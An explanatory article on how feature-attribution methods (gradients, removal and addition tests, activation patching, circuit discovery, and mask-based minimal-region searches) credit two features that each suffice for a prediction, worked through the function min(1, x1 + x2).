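# Should feature attribution credit both of two features that each suffice for a prediction?

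## What does it mean for two features each to suffice?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share of the credit. Suppose an image classifier, a model that labels photographs, returns "dog" for a picture of two dogs. It still returns "dog" if we paint over either dog alone, but not if we paint over both. Each dog is enough for the label, and the model had both, so it is unclear how much credit each one should get.

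Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, say that repeated objects of one class are very common in the real world. They show photographs of several dogs in which Grad-CAM, an earlier method that lays a heat map over the image, highlights some of the dogs poorly. The same pattern occurs in text. A search engine that writes its own answers may retrieve two web pages containing the same fact, and Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, observe that removing either page may then barely change the quality of the answer. They want to pay publishers according to attribution scores, so the way credit is divided between the two pages would affect how much each publisher earns.

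### Features and their absence

A feature is any part of the input that receives credit as a unit, such as a column in a table of patient data, a word, or a patch of an image. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) use the word for a group of pixels together with their values, which fits the dogs well. An attribution is the number a method gives to one feature for one output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and describe them as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the input features.

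Many methods test what a feature does by removing it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so removing one usually means replacing it with something else. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, identified 26 methods that rely on some kind of removal. The substitutes include zeros, default values, a blurred copy of the region, the output of a generative model, and values drawn from other examples in the data.

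The neutral values that stand for absence form the reference, which much of the literature calls the baseline. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest that users choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. For pictures of handwritten digits, they used an input of all zeros because the background is zero. For DNA sequences, they used the expected background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence.

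### The running example

The two dogs reduce to a function of two numbers,

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2),

with the input at (1, 1) and the reference at (0, 0). Read x1 = 1 as "the left dog is there" and x1 = 0 as "the left dog is gone", and likewise x2 for the right dog. Removing a feature means setting its 1 to 0, which allows four situations.

| Features present | x1 + x2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
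| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First alone | 1 | 1 |
| Second alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

In the last row the sum is 2, but the cap holds the output at 1. This is saturation, which means that further evidence no longer changes the output. Shrikumar and colleagues introduce the problem with the same function, drawn as a tiny neural network. The two features are also redundant, because either can replace the other without changing this output. A function can be saturated without having redundant features, as min(1, x1) is at x1 = 2, since it has only one feature. Khakzar and colleagues recreated the situation in a real image network, with two artificial patches in place of the dogs, and named the test "feature saturation".

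The table records what Sarpong and Commey call a value function, which takes a set of features and returns the prediction when the model can use only those features. Two features make four such sets.

The entries depend on the reference. If the reference is (1/2, 1/2), the output with neither feature is min(1, 1) = 1, so all four entries are 1 and there is no credit to assign. Removing a feature could instead mean replacing it with a random draw from data in which each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The average output with both features removed is then 3/4, since three of the four equally likely pairs contain a 1, which leaves only 1/4 of the output to attribute.

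The table also leaves out values between absence and presence. The function max(x1, x2) and the capped sum have the same four entries, but at (1/2, 1/2) the maximum is 1/2 and the capped sum is 1.

### Sufficient and necessary

A set of features is sufficient if keeping it and removing everything else preserves the output. It is necessary if removing only that set changes the output. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) apply these definitions to pixels. They test sufficiency by masking everything outside a candidate region and necessity by masking only the region, and each time they check whether the classifier still returns its original label.

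In the running example, each feature is sufficient because it alone gives 1, the same output as both together. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as necessary if removing it returns the output, within some tolerance, to its average over reference inputs. The pair is necessary by this definition, but neither feature is necessary by itself, because the output drops to 0 only when both are removed. Each feature by itself is also a minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any member is removed, whereas the pair is sufficient but not minimal.

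With only two features, "the first is sufficient" and "the second is not necessary" describe the same row of the table. With a third feature, the two claims differ, because removing the second feature leaves two features instead of one.

Only a test can show whether a given pair of dogs behaves like the running example. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that a classifier labels "Labrador retriever". The label stays the same when the white dog is removed but changes to "English foxhound" when the black dog is removed. The black dog is therefore necessary for this label and the white dog cannot replace it, though a person looking for a dog would accept either. A region can also suffice when a person would not expect it to. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler,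 Kelly and Kroening (2023) found three regions in a photograph of a tennis player that each sufficed for the label "racket". Two overlap the racket, and the third is a piece of the player's shorts. The network's confidence was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for the other two regions (around 0.23).

### An AND, a plain sum and an unequal pair

Two other functions are easy to mistake for the running example. One is an AND, min(x1, x2), which gives 1 only if both features are present, like a classifier that returns "wedding" only for pictures with a bride and a groom. The other is a plain sum, (x1 + x2)/2, in which each feature adds 1/2 regardless of the other. The last column below shows a redundant pair whose features are not equally good.

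| Features present | Running example: min(1, x1 + x2) | AND: min(x1, x2) | Plain sum: (x1 + x2)/2 | Unequal pair: min(1, x1 + 0.8·x2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows are the same for every function, so comparing only the full input with the reference can't distinguish them. The functions differ in the middle rows, which can be checked by adding the two single-feature outputs and comparing the total with the output for both features. The total is 2 for the running example, 0 for the AND, and 1 for the plain sum, while the output for both features is 1 in each case.

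In the AND, each feature is necessary and neither is sufficient, the reverse of the running example. In the plain sum, removing one feature leaves 0.5, which is neither the full output nor the reference output, so with a small tolerance neither feature is sufficient, and removing either one alone does not return the output to zero. If the model turns its score into a label at a threshold of 0.4, either feature is enough for the label, but at a threshold of 0.6 both are required. The same pair of features can therefore be additive for the score and redundant for the label. In practice, the label can stay the same even when the score drops sharply. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a network labels "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, and a small region of it that keeps the label on its own with confidence 0.04.

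All four rows need checking. The bottom row can't be inferred from the middle ones, because two features could in principle each give 1 alone and 0 together. Kelly and Chockler took a small region sufficient for an image classifier to return "ladybug" and added a few more pixels from the same photograph. The label changed to "adolescent newt", although the classifier labels the whole photograph "ladybug". In the top row, if the model returns the same label for a fully masked image, the empty set is already sufficient, and a region that keeps the label on its own may have contributed nothing to it.

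In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about text and images, on each of two inputs alone and on both together. If each input alone reproduced the joint answer, the item counted as one where either sufficed. If neither did, it counted as one that needed both. Two of the tasks present the same problem as text and as a picture, so the inputs are redundant by design. Yet each version sufficed alone on only 80.9% of the items in a task about the parity of functions and 54.6% in a task about flows through a graph. In a film-genre task with a plot summary and a poster, 38% of the items needed both. No run left out both inputs, so an item counts as "either sufficed" even if the model would have given the same answer to the bare question. The share of truly redundant items may therefore be lower than reported.

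The unequal pair has a counterpart in the search engine. For each point in the answer, Patel and colleagues score a set of documents by the support its best document gives to that point. Two documents that score 1 and 0.8 on a single point reproduce the last column of the table, since removing the first lowers the set's score by 0.2 and removing the second leaves it unchanged. Whether the second is sufficient depends on how much of the output a feature must preserve. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) requires a region to keep at least 90% of the confidence for the whole image, and by that standard only the first feature suffices. At a threshold of 80%, both would.

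### The possible answers

For the running example, a method could give any of four answers, written here as credit to the first feature and credit to the second:

- zero to both: (0, 0)
- everything to one of them: (1, 0) or (0, 1)
- a share to each: (1/2, 1/2)
- full credit to each: (1, 1)

The output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. An attribution satisfies completeness if its credits add up to that rise. Giving all the credit to one feature satisfies completeness, and so does splitting it between the two. Giving neither feature any credit violates it because the total is 0, as does giving each full credit, which makes the total 2. Khakzar and colleagues think a method should credit the two features equally. Sarpong and Commey are more cautious, arguing that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers.

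Covert and colleagues distinguish methods that score every feature from methods that select a subset, and much of the disagreement over redundant features follows the same division. Minimal-region attribution selects a subset by finding the smallest region of the input that preserves the prediction when everything else is removed, or the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. It then credits whatever lies inside that region.

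Fair-distribution attribution divides the output among the features according to a fixed rule. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which assigns each feature a number.

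## Why can both features receive zero, and what changes if features are added instead of removed?

Several common methods give both features of the running example zero credit, returning (0, 0). Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in one feature, and at (1, 1) the output does not change because it has already reached its cap. Others remove one feature completely but leave the other in place, which is enough to keep the output at 1. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

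### The gradient at a saturated input

Shrikumar and colleagues build min(1, x1 + x2) from a single hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), and an output, y = 1 − h. The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. At the reference (0, 0), h = 1, so y = 0. At the input (1, 1), the ReLU turns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 into 0, so h = 0 and y = 1.

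The gradient of a function lists its slopes, one for each feature. The slope is how much the output changes per unit of change in the feature, for a very small change. While x1 + x2 is below 1, raising either feature raises y by the same amount, so both slopes are 1. Above 1, the hidden unit always outputs 0, so both slopes are 0. The input (1, 1) has a sum of 2, so a method that uses the gradient as its attribution gives both features zero. A popular variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which also gives each feature 0 × 1 = 0.

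Guided backpropagation also gives both features zero. The method passes a signal backward from the output to the inputs and discards it at a ReLU if it is negative. Since y = 1 − h, the signal that reaches the hidden unit is −1, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, so the method discards it. The features would therefore get zero even without saturation, for example at (0.3, 0.3), where the output is 0.6 and both slopes are 1.

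Gradients can give a feature no credit even when it is the function's only feature. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a reference of x = 0 and an input of x = 2. The output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, but the function is flat above x = 1, so its slope at 2 is 0 and x gets no credit. This breaks a rule they call sensitivity, which requires a feature to receive a non-zero attribution if the input and reference differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. They say that in practice this causes gradients to focus on irrelevant features, and illustrate it with a photograph of a fireboat.

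Methods that measure the change from the reference, such as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, give x the full credit of 1 here.

### Removing one feature while the other stays

Removal also passes the one-feature test, because setting x from 2 to 0 crosses the flat region and the output falls from 1 to 0. At (1, 1) in the running example, setting either feature alone to 0 doesn't change the output, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1.

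Researchers call this test leave-one-out, or occlusion when they cover part of an image. In-silico mutagenesis, a version for DNA models, mutates one position of the sequence at a time. If a sequence contains two copies of a pattern and the model needs only one, damaging either copy alone doesn't change the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may underestimate features whose contribution has saturated. They also note that every removal requires another run of the model, which adds computation.

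The gradient and the removal test fail under different conditions. In the running example, the gradient is zero wherever x1 + x2 is above 1, whereas removing the first feature has no effect only if x2 is at least 1. At (0.6, 0.6), the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, but removing either feature lowers the output to 0.6, so the removal test gives each a credit of 0.4. The reverse can happen with max(x1, x2). At (1, 1), raising either feature raises the output, so the function isn't flat there, but removing either feature leaves the output at 1.

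The zeros that removal produces violate completeness but not the sensitivity rule. That rule applies only when the input and the reference differ in one feature, and here they differ in two. One-at-a-time removal always satisfies it, because when only one feature differs, removing that feature restores the reference, so the feature gets the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that completeness implies sensitivity, and the removal test on the running example shows that the converse is false.

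A credit of zero is correct if it describes the effect of removing one feature while keeping the other. If someone paints over the left dog and leaves the right one, the label will not change. But two zeros don't mean that the model uses neither dog. If an analyst deletes two columns from a table because each scored zero, the predictions may become much less accurate.

### Adding one feature to the reference

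The test can also start at (0, 0), where the output is 0, and add a single feature. Either feature alone raises the output to 1, so each receives a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Each feature now gets credit because its effect is measured with the other absent, rather than present as in the removal test.

An AND function reverses the pattern because it needs both features. The table shows the results of both tests for the running example and the three functions that resemble it.

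| Function | Credits from removing | Credits from adding | Output rises by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example: min(1, x1 + x2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| AND: min(x1, x2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Plain sum: (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Unequal pair: min(1, x1 + 0.8·x2) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 1 |

In the two middle columns, the credit one feature gets from adding plus the credit the other gets from removal always equals the full rise in output from the reference to the input. To see why, suppose we add the first feature to the reference and then add the second. The first step is the adding test for the first feature, and the second step is the removal test for the second feature, run backward. Together they take the output from its reference value to its input value. For the unequal pair, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Adding therefore overcounts by the same amount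 that removal undercounts, so if the removal credits total 0, the adding credits must total 2.

With more than two features, a feature can get zero from both the removal test and the addition test. Consider a model that returns 1 if at least two of three features are present, and an input that has all three. Removing one feature leaves two, so the output stays at 1. Adding one feature to an empty reference gives only one, so the output stays at 0. Every feature therefore gets zero from both tests, and only a test that removes or adds two features at once shows that they matter.

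Adding features one at a time also has a practical drawback: it may give the model inputs very different from its training data. If a photograph is divided into many patches, adding one patch to a blank background produces an almost blank picture, while removing one leaves the photograph almost complete. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related concern about the Shapley approach, which mixes parts of the input with parts of the reference. They warn that some mixtures may be very different from anything in the training data, and that the attributions may reflect this difference.

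### Noising and denoising inside a language model

Researchers run the same pair of tests on the internal components of language models, such as attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and replaces some of its activations, the numbers its components produce, with activations saved from a run on a different prompt.

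*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference between removing and adding with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Suppose we want to explain the model's behaviour on the first, the clean prompt, and use the second as the corrupted prompt. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts corrupted activations to find which replacements break the answer "Rome". Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations to find which ones restore "Rome". With the corrupted activation as the reference, noising removes a component's contribution and denoising adds it.

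They then consider a component C that fires if A or B does. Denoising either A or B alone restores the output. Noising either one alone does nothing because the other is still clean, so only noising C breaks the output. (The published text says "denoising" twice in describing this last case, where the argument requires "noising".) If C needs both A and B, the results swap, so noising identifies all three components and denoising identifies only C.

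Unlike the features in the running example, components feed into one another. C passes the denoising test in both cases because its saved activation already contains the clean contributions of A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising flags the head, the neuron and the representations of the two words, whereas denoising single components flags only the neuron. A component that restores the answer may therefore be only the last step in a computation done mostly by earlier components.

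Real models contain something close to an OR gate. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the language model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers produce this answer, and when researchers disable them, other heads that were previously inactive take over. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating the original and backup heads as an OR gate, though they note that the replacement is incomplete, citing a finding that the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. In that case, a removal test still detects the other 30%, so it understates the importance of the original heads but does not reduce it to zero. Unlike the second dog in the photograph, the backups also change their behaviour when the original heads are disabled.

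*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states the asymmetry as a theorem about components that each carry part of a signal. Patching a component's activation from a donor input into a run on a receiving input shifts the signal by the component's weight times the difference between its activations on the two inputs. The effect of ablating (disabling) the component depends on its weight times its activation on the receiving input alone. Neither quantity limits the size of the other without further assumptions. If n components each carry enough of the difference to flip the output, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating one leaves the other n − 1 in place, so a researcher who ran only ablations would call each component dispensable.

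How far apart the two tests are can be measured. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect found by noising equals the effect found by denoising plus an interaction term. With two features, and with the running example's notation, that term is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

The interaction between the two features is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the running example, +1 for the AND, and 0 for the plain sum. When the first feature is a component of a language model, the second is everything that bypasses that component, so a negative value means the rest of the model can produce some of the component's effect without it.

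They ranked the attention heads of several models by each test and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 means the same order. On GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a task that changes one word between singular and plural. For the task with John and Mary, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 when the prompt differed more from the original. On GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the more different prompt was only 0.15. The choice of test can therefore matter very little or a great deal for the same behaviour, depending on how much the two prompts differ.

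Backup heads ranked low under noising because their interaction term was negative. However, heads that detect a repeated name or look at the previous word scored near zero under denoising, because they matter only when other heads are also active. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers compiled from short programs, which researchers use to check circuit-discovery methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and prompt pair, so a method could do well on such a benchmark without being tested on an OR gate.

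### Searching for OR gates in circuits

Circuit discovery looks for a small set of a model's connections that carries out a given task. Most searches use noising, and their results for an OR gate depend on how the noising is done. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three searches on a toy transformer, adapting an earlier test by the developers of ACDC, one of the three. The toy model has two attention heads that each output 1, followed by the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the heads' outputs, as in the running example.

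- ACDC removes connections one by one and makes each removal permanent if the output barely changes. It drops the first head it tests, because the second still suffices. When it reaches the second head, the first is already gone, so removal now changes the output and the second head stays. The order of testing decides which head survives.
- EAP estimates every connection's effect from gradients, with all the other connections in place. Both heads have negligible effects, and EAP keeps neither.
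- EdgePruning learns a mask over the connections under pressure to keep the mask small, and retains one head. The mask's starting values determine which.

When Chen and colleagues switched the searches to denoising, all three found both heads. On an AND gate, all three found both heads with noising, but with denoising ACDC and EdgePruning each found one and EAP found none. Their general result is that noising can recover all the inputs of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, and the reverse is true of denoising. Both methods recover the inputs of an adder, their name for a gate that behaves like the plain sum.

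These differences provide a way to label connections. A connection that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an adder. The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, connections that belong to adders appear only there and are mislabeled AND.

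Chen and colleagues checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if one missing input already disables the gate, while in adders it did considerably more. Removing a single connection from an OR gate had little effect, but the labelling rule almost guarantees this, because a connection is labelled OR only if the noising search left it out. The functions of the connected heads are more persuasive evidence. OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function, such as several heads that all detect a repeated pattern, whereas AND gates tended to join heads with different functions.

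They also compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by noising and denoising together, on three tasks and at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from the model hurt task performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as one would expect if the noising circuit had omitted working alternatives. The gap was widest for EAP, the search that finds neither input of an OR gate.

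Chen and colleagues also tested consistency by running each search with 30 random seeds and counting the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. On the task with John and Mary, noising circuits of 5,000 connections differed from one another on more connections than combined circuits did: 127 more with ACDC, 509.5 more with EdgePruning and 14.5 more with EAP. At 100 connections, the gaps were 3.4, 8.4 and 0.6. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth to the larger number of OR gates in bigger circuits, but bigger circuits also have more connections on which two runs can differ. As a share of circuit size, the gap falls from 3.4% to 2.5% for ACDC and rises from 8.4% to 10.2% for EdgePruning. EAP's smaller gap is better evidence for their explanation than the growth is, because EAP makes no arbitrary choice between two inputs when it keeps neither.

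A circuit needs only one working input per OR gate to reproduce the model's output, so including the others takes up space without improving its accuracy. In the same experiments, the combined circuits reproduced the model about as well as the noising circuits, while circuits from denoising alone did worse because they lack parts of the AND gates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to directly demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits. Finding every OR input helps when someone wants to switch a behaviour off.

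Unlearning tries to make a model lose a dangerous ability while keeping the rest. If two paths to harmful knowledge form an OR gate, disabling one leaves the knowledge accessible through the other. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) label gates by noising and denoising, translate the circuits into logical formulas, and use a solver to choose which neurons to modify. In tests on knowledge relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on harmful replies, they report better forgetting and less damage to other abilities than earlier methods that locate neurons. They compare whole procedures, each with its own way of choosing and retraining neurons, so the results don't isolate how much the OR labels contributed.

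*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch shows only that a set of components is sufficient to shift the behaviour, since other pathways may be equally sufficient, and recommends testing both denoising and noising. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the combined search to two larger language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, at successive points during further training. The circuits changed substantially, even for a pronoun task on which the model started above 85% accuracy. An OR gate found before such training may therefore no longer be one afterward.

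It is uncertain how common such redundancy is. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backups by removing a whole circuit and then searching the rest of the model for another. Searching after removal avoids the masking in the running example, because once the first feature is gone, removing the second does change the output. In all four models, the second search recovered almost none of the behaviour. According to the study, a backup could still be spread over many connections or appear only with different data. Redundancy could also lie inside the removed circuit. If the first search had already found both inputs of an OR gate, there would have been no backup left for the second to find.

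## Why does a search for the smallest region tend to keep only one feature?

Minimal-region attribution searches for the smallest part of the input that preserves the output, rather than testing features one at a time. In the running example, either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so adding the other would enlarge the region without changing the output. The search therefore returns (1, 0) or (0, 1). The opposite search, for the smallest region whose removal changes the prediction, returns both features, because the output stays at 1 when only one is removed.

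### Optimising a mask

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) sets up both searches for image classifiers with a mask that gives every pixel a number m between 0 and 1. A pixel stays unchanged at m = 1, is partly replaced at values in between, and at m = 0 is fully replaced by a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. The classifier then scores the masked image for the class in question.

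The preservation game looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score. It minimises

k × (sum of m over all pixels) − score of the masked image.

The deletion game looks for the smallest part whose loss destroys the score. It minimises

k × (sum of 1 − m over all pixels) + score of the masked image.

The first term adds a penalty of k for each pixel kept in the preservation game or deleted in the deletion game. The second term favors a high score in the preservation game and a low one in the deletion game.

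Covert and colleagues point out that an exact solution would require scoring all 2^d subsets of d features. Fong and Vedaldi use a mask of 28 × 28 = 784 values for one of their networks, so even a mask of zeros and ones would have about 10^236 settings. They use gradient descent instead. At each of 300 steps, they compute how the total loss changes with each mask value and move every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

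Repeating the gradient step helps with saturation. A single gradient gives both features of the running example zero. In the preservation game, however, the penalty on kept pixels still lowers the mask, and once m1 + m2 drops to 1, any further reduction also lowers the output.

The search can also find a region that suffices for the wrong reason. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that changes the prediction for a picture of a cup by adding swirls along its rim. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) ran a search on an entirely black image and could make four networks predict any of 998 classes. When they barred neurons from responding more strongly to the masked image than to the original, the success rate fell to 0.1% or less. Without such a safeguard, the search may return a mask that contains neither of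 the two dogs. Fong and Vedaldi guard against this by shifting the image randomly by a few pixels, penalising abrupt changes in the mask, and enlarging the mask from a low resolution.

### What keeping and deleting cost

Suppose each feature in the running example has a single mask value, either 0 or 1, so k is the penalty for a whole feature.

| Features kept | Output | Preservation cost | Deletion cost |
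| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2k |
| Either one | 1 | k − 1 | 1 + k |
| Both | 1 | 2k − 1 | 1 |

In the preservation game, keeping one feature minimizes the objective for any k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.3, the objective is 0 for keeping neither feature, −0.7 for keeping one and −0.4 for keeping both. Its value is the same whichever single feature is kept, so the objective doesn't favor either one. Above k = 1, the penalty for keeping a feature exceeds the output it preserves, so the search keeps neither.

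The deletion game deletes both features or neither. It minimizes the output plus a penalty of k for each deleted feature. Deleting one feature leaves the output at 1, so the total rises from 1 to 1 + k. Deleting both brings the output to 0, for a total of 2k. The search therefore deletes both when k is below 1/2 and neither when k is above 1/2.

Of the two removal-based searches, therefore, only the preservation game picks one of two redundant features. The results are reversed for the AND, min(x1, x2), where the preservation game keeps both features if k is below 1/2 and the deletion game deletes an arbitrary one if k is below 1. For the plain sum, both games select both features if k is below 1/2.

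Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, use Fong and Vedaldi's procedure to show the difference on a photograph of seals. The smallest region that suffices for the prediction contains only one seal, including part of a face with whiskers. The classifier is over 90% confident that this fragment is a seal, though they think even a person would find it hard to recognise. The smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction is much larger and includes the evidence for all the seals.

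On ordinary photographs, Wagner and colleagues generally found smaller regions with deletion than with preservation. They suggest that suppressing a small part of the image is often enough to change the label, for example from one breed of dog to another, whereas producing a label requires sufficient evidence. A deletion region much larger than the preservation region therefore hints at redundancy.

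The two games also support different claims. Fong and Vedaldi call the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck "minimally sufficient parts", but they found these regions with the deletion game. A successful deletion shows that a region is necessary, not that it is sufficient. If the model computes an AND of two features, the region could contain only one of them, which does nothing by itself.

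Dabkowski and Gal combine the preservation and deletion games, looking for a region that suffices alone and whose removal leaves nothing sufficient. A simple version for the running example adds the output of the discarded part to the preservation cost. The total is then 1 for keeping neither feature, k for keeping one, and 2k − 1 for keeping both, so keeping both gives the lowest total for any k below 1. If the discarded part's output is given weight w, keeping both gives a lower total than keeping one whenever k is below w.

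The paper's actual formula is different but heavily favours keeping both seals. In the main experiment, the penalty for size is at most 0.001, even for a mask that covers the whole image, while leaving a sufficient seal outside the mask can add a penalty of up to 5. There is also a penalty on rough edges, but leaving out a seal to save area would almost never reduce the total.

### Keeping part of each feature

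Real masks can take values between 0 and 1, so the search can keep half of each feature. In the running example, the output is min(1, m1 + m2) and the preservation cost is k(m1 + m2) − min(1, m1 + m2). For k between 0 and 1, every pair with m1 + m2 = 1 has the same cost, k − 1, including (1, 0), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). The objective therefore does not favour keeping one feature over keeping part of each.

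The tie depends on half a patch supplying exactly half the evidence. If a share m of a patch instead supplies m² of the evidence, half a patch supplies only a quarter. A network might behave this way if it needs a nearly complete face to detect a dog. Two half patches then supply only 1/2, while one whole patch supplies 1. To reach 1 with an even split, the search has to keep 71% of each patch, for a total of 1.41 patches, which is more than the single patch that would be enough alone.

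If a fraction m of a patch supplies √m of the whole patch's evidence, half a patch supplies 71% of it, and splitting the region between the two patches takes less area than keeping one. A quarter of each patch supplies 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, as much evidence as one whole patch in half the area.

The table gives the costs at k = 0.5. Its last column shows where gradient descent in small steps ends if the mask starts at (1, 0.99), with the second feature 1% lower.

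| Evidence from a share m of a patch | Cost of one whole patch | Cost of the best even split | Result from (1, 0.99) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m | −0.5 | −0.5, at (0.5, 0.5) | (0.505, 0.495) |
| m² | −0.5 | −0.29, at (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| √m | −0.5 | −0.75, at (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

At first, the output stays at 1 in all three cases, and the penalty lowers both mask values at the same rate. In the first row, the search stops as soon as the total reaches 1, so the small initial difference remains. In the second row, the stronger patch gives more evidence per unit of mask, so the search strengthens it and drops the other, which turns a 1% initial difference into a 100% difference in the result. In the third row, the weaker patch gives more evidence per unit of mask, so it catches up.

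"Half a patch" can mean the whole patch at half strength or half of its pixels at full strength, and a network may respond quite differently to the two. The seal photograph suggests that a few pixels can provide most of the evidence, and one piece of a face was already enough for over 90% confidence. Sharing the region between two faces would make it smaller only if two pieces with less total area than that one worked as well.

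### Fixing the area

The result of either game depends on k, and no value of k is obviously right, because score and area have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead and look for the smooth mask of exactly that area with the highest score. They do this for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, then report the smallest area whose mask scores at least as high as the full image. They call this mask an extremal perturbation.

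To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, with as many of each as the area requires. Any difference adds a heavy penalty, which pushes each pixel towards fully kept or fully blurred. The penalty therefore discourages keeping both dogs at half strength, but not keeping half the pixels of each.

Fong and colleagues emphasise that a single extremal mask lets us draw a conclusion about a whole family of masks, since any smaller one falls short of the required score. We can't infer from it whether other masks of the same size reach that score. In the running example, each feature has its own extremal mask, and the method reports whichever one the search reaches.

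A larger budget makes room for both features but doesn't require the search to keep both. Suppose each feature is a patch that covers 10% of the image. With a budget of 10%, one patch gives the full output of 1. With a budget of 20%, both patches fit, but the output is still 1. One patch plus any other 10% of the image scores just as well, so the search could fill the spare area with the second patch or with background.

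In a real network, a second sufficient feature may still raise the score. Fong and colleagues maximise the score before the softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. That score can keep rising after the probability has levelled off. In one of their examples, about 15% of a porcupine photograph scores higher than the whole picture. If a second dog still raises the score and the mask has area to spare, the mask will probably cover both dogs. One dog alone would then fall short of the full image's score, so the smallest acceptable mask might need both.

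Fong and colleagues add up masks of several sizes and blur the total to produce a graded map for a test that requires a highest point. Suppose the area budgets are 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the image has the same two patches of 10%. If the search always starts with the first patch and puts spare area in the second, the first patch receives 27.5 units and the second receives 10. The map makes the first patch look almost three times as important, though the two matter equally.

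*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) uses a version of the preservation game to explain predictions from sequences such as medical records. It returns to penalizing the region's size because it is unclear which area to choose for complicated data, and trying several areas means training several masks. The penalty lets the region's size vary from case to case, but its weight, k, must again be chosen.

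### Adding noise inside the network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, run a similar search on a network's internal activations. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), adds noise at an intermediate layer whose activations still correspond to places in the image. It replaces each activation R with

m × R + (1 − m) × noise,

where the noise has the same average and spread as that activation normally has. With m = 1, the activation passes through unchanged, and with m = 0, only noise remains. The search minimises the classification error plus β times an estimate of how much information about the original activations gets through. It starts with m at about 0.993 everywhere, so that almost everything passes, and takes ten steps of gradient descent. The heat map shows the remaining information at each location in bits.

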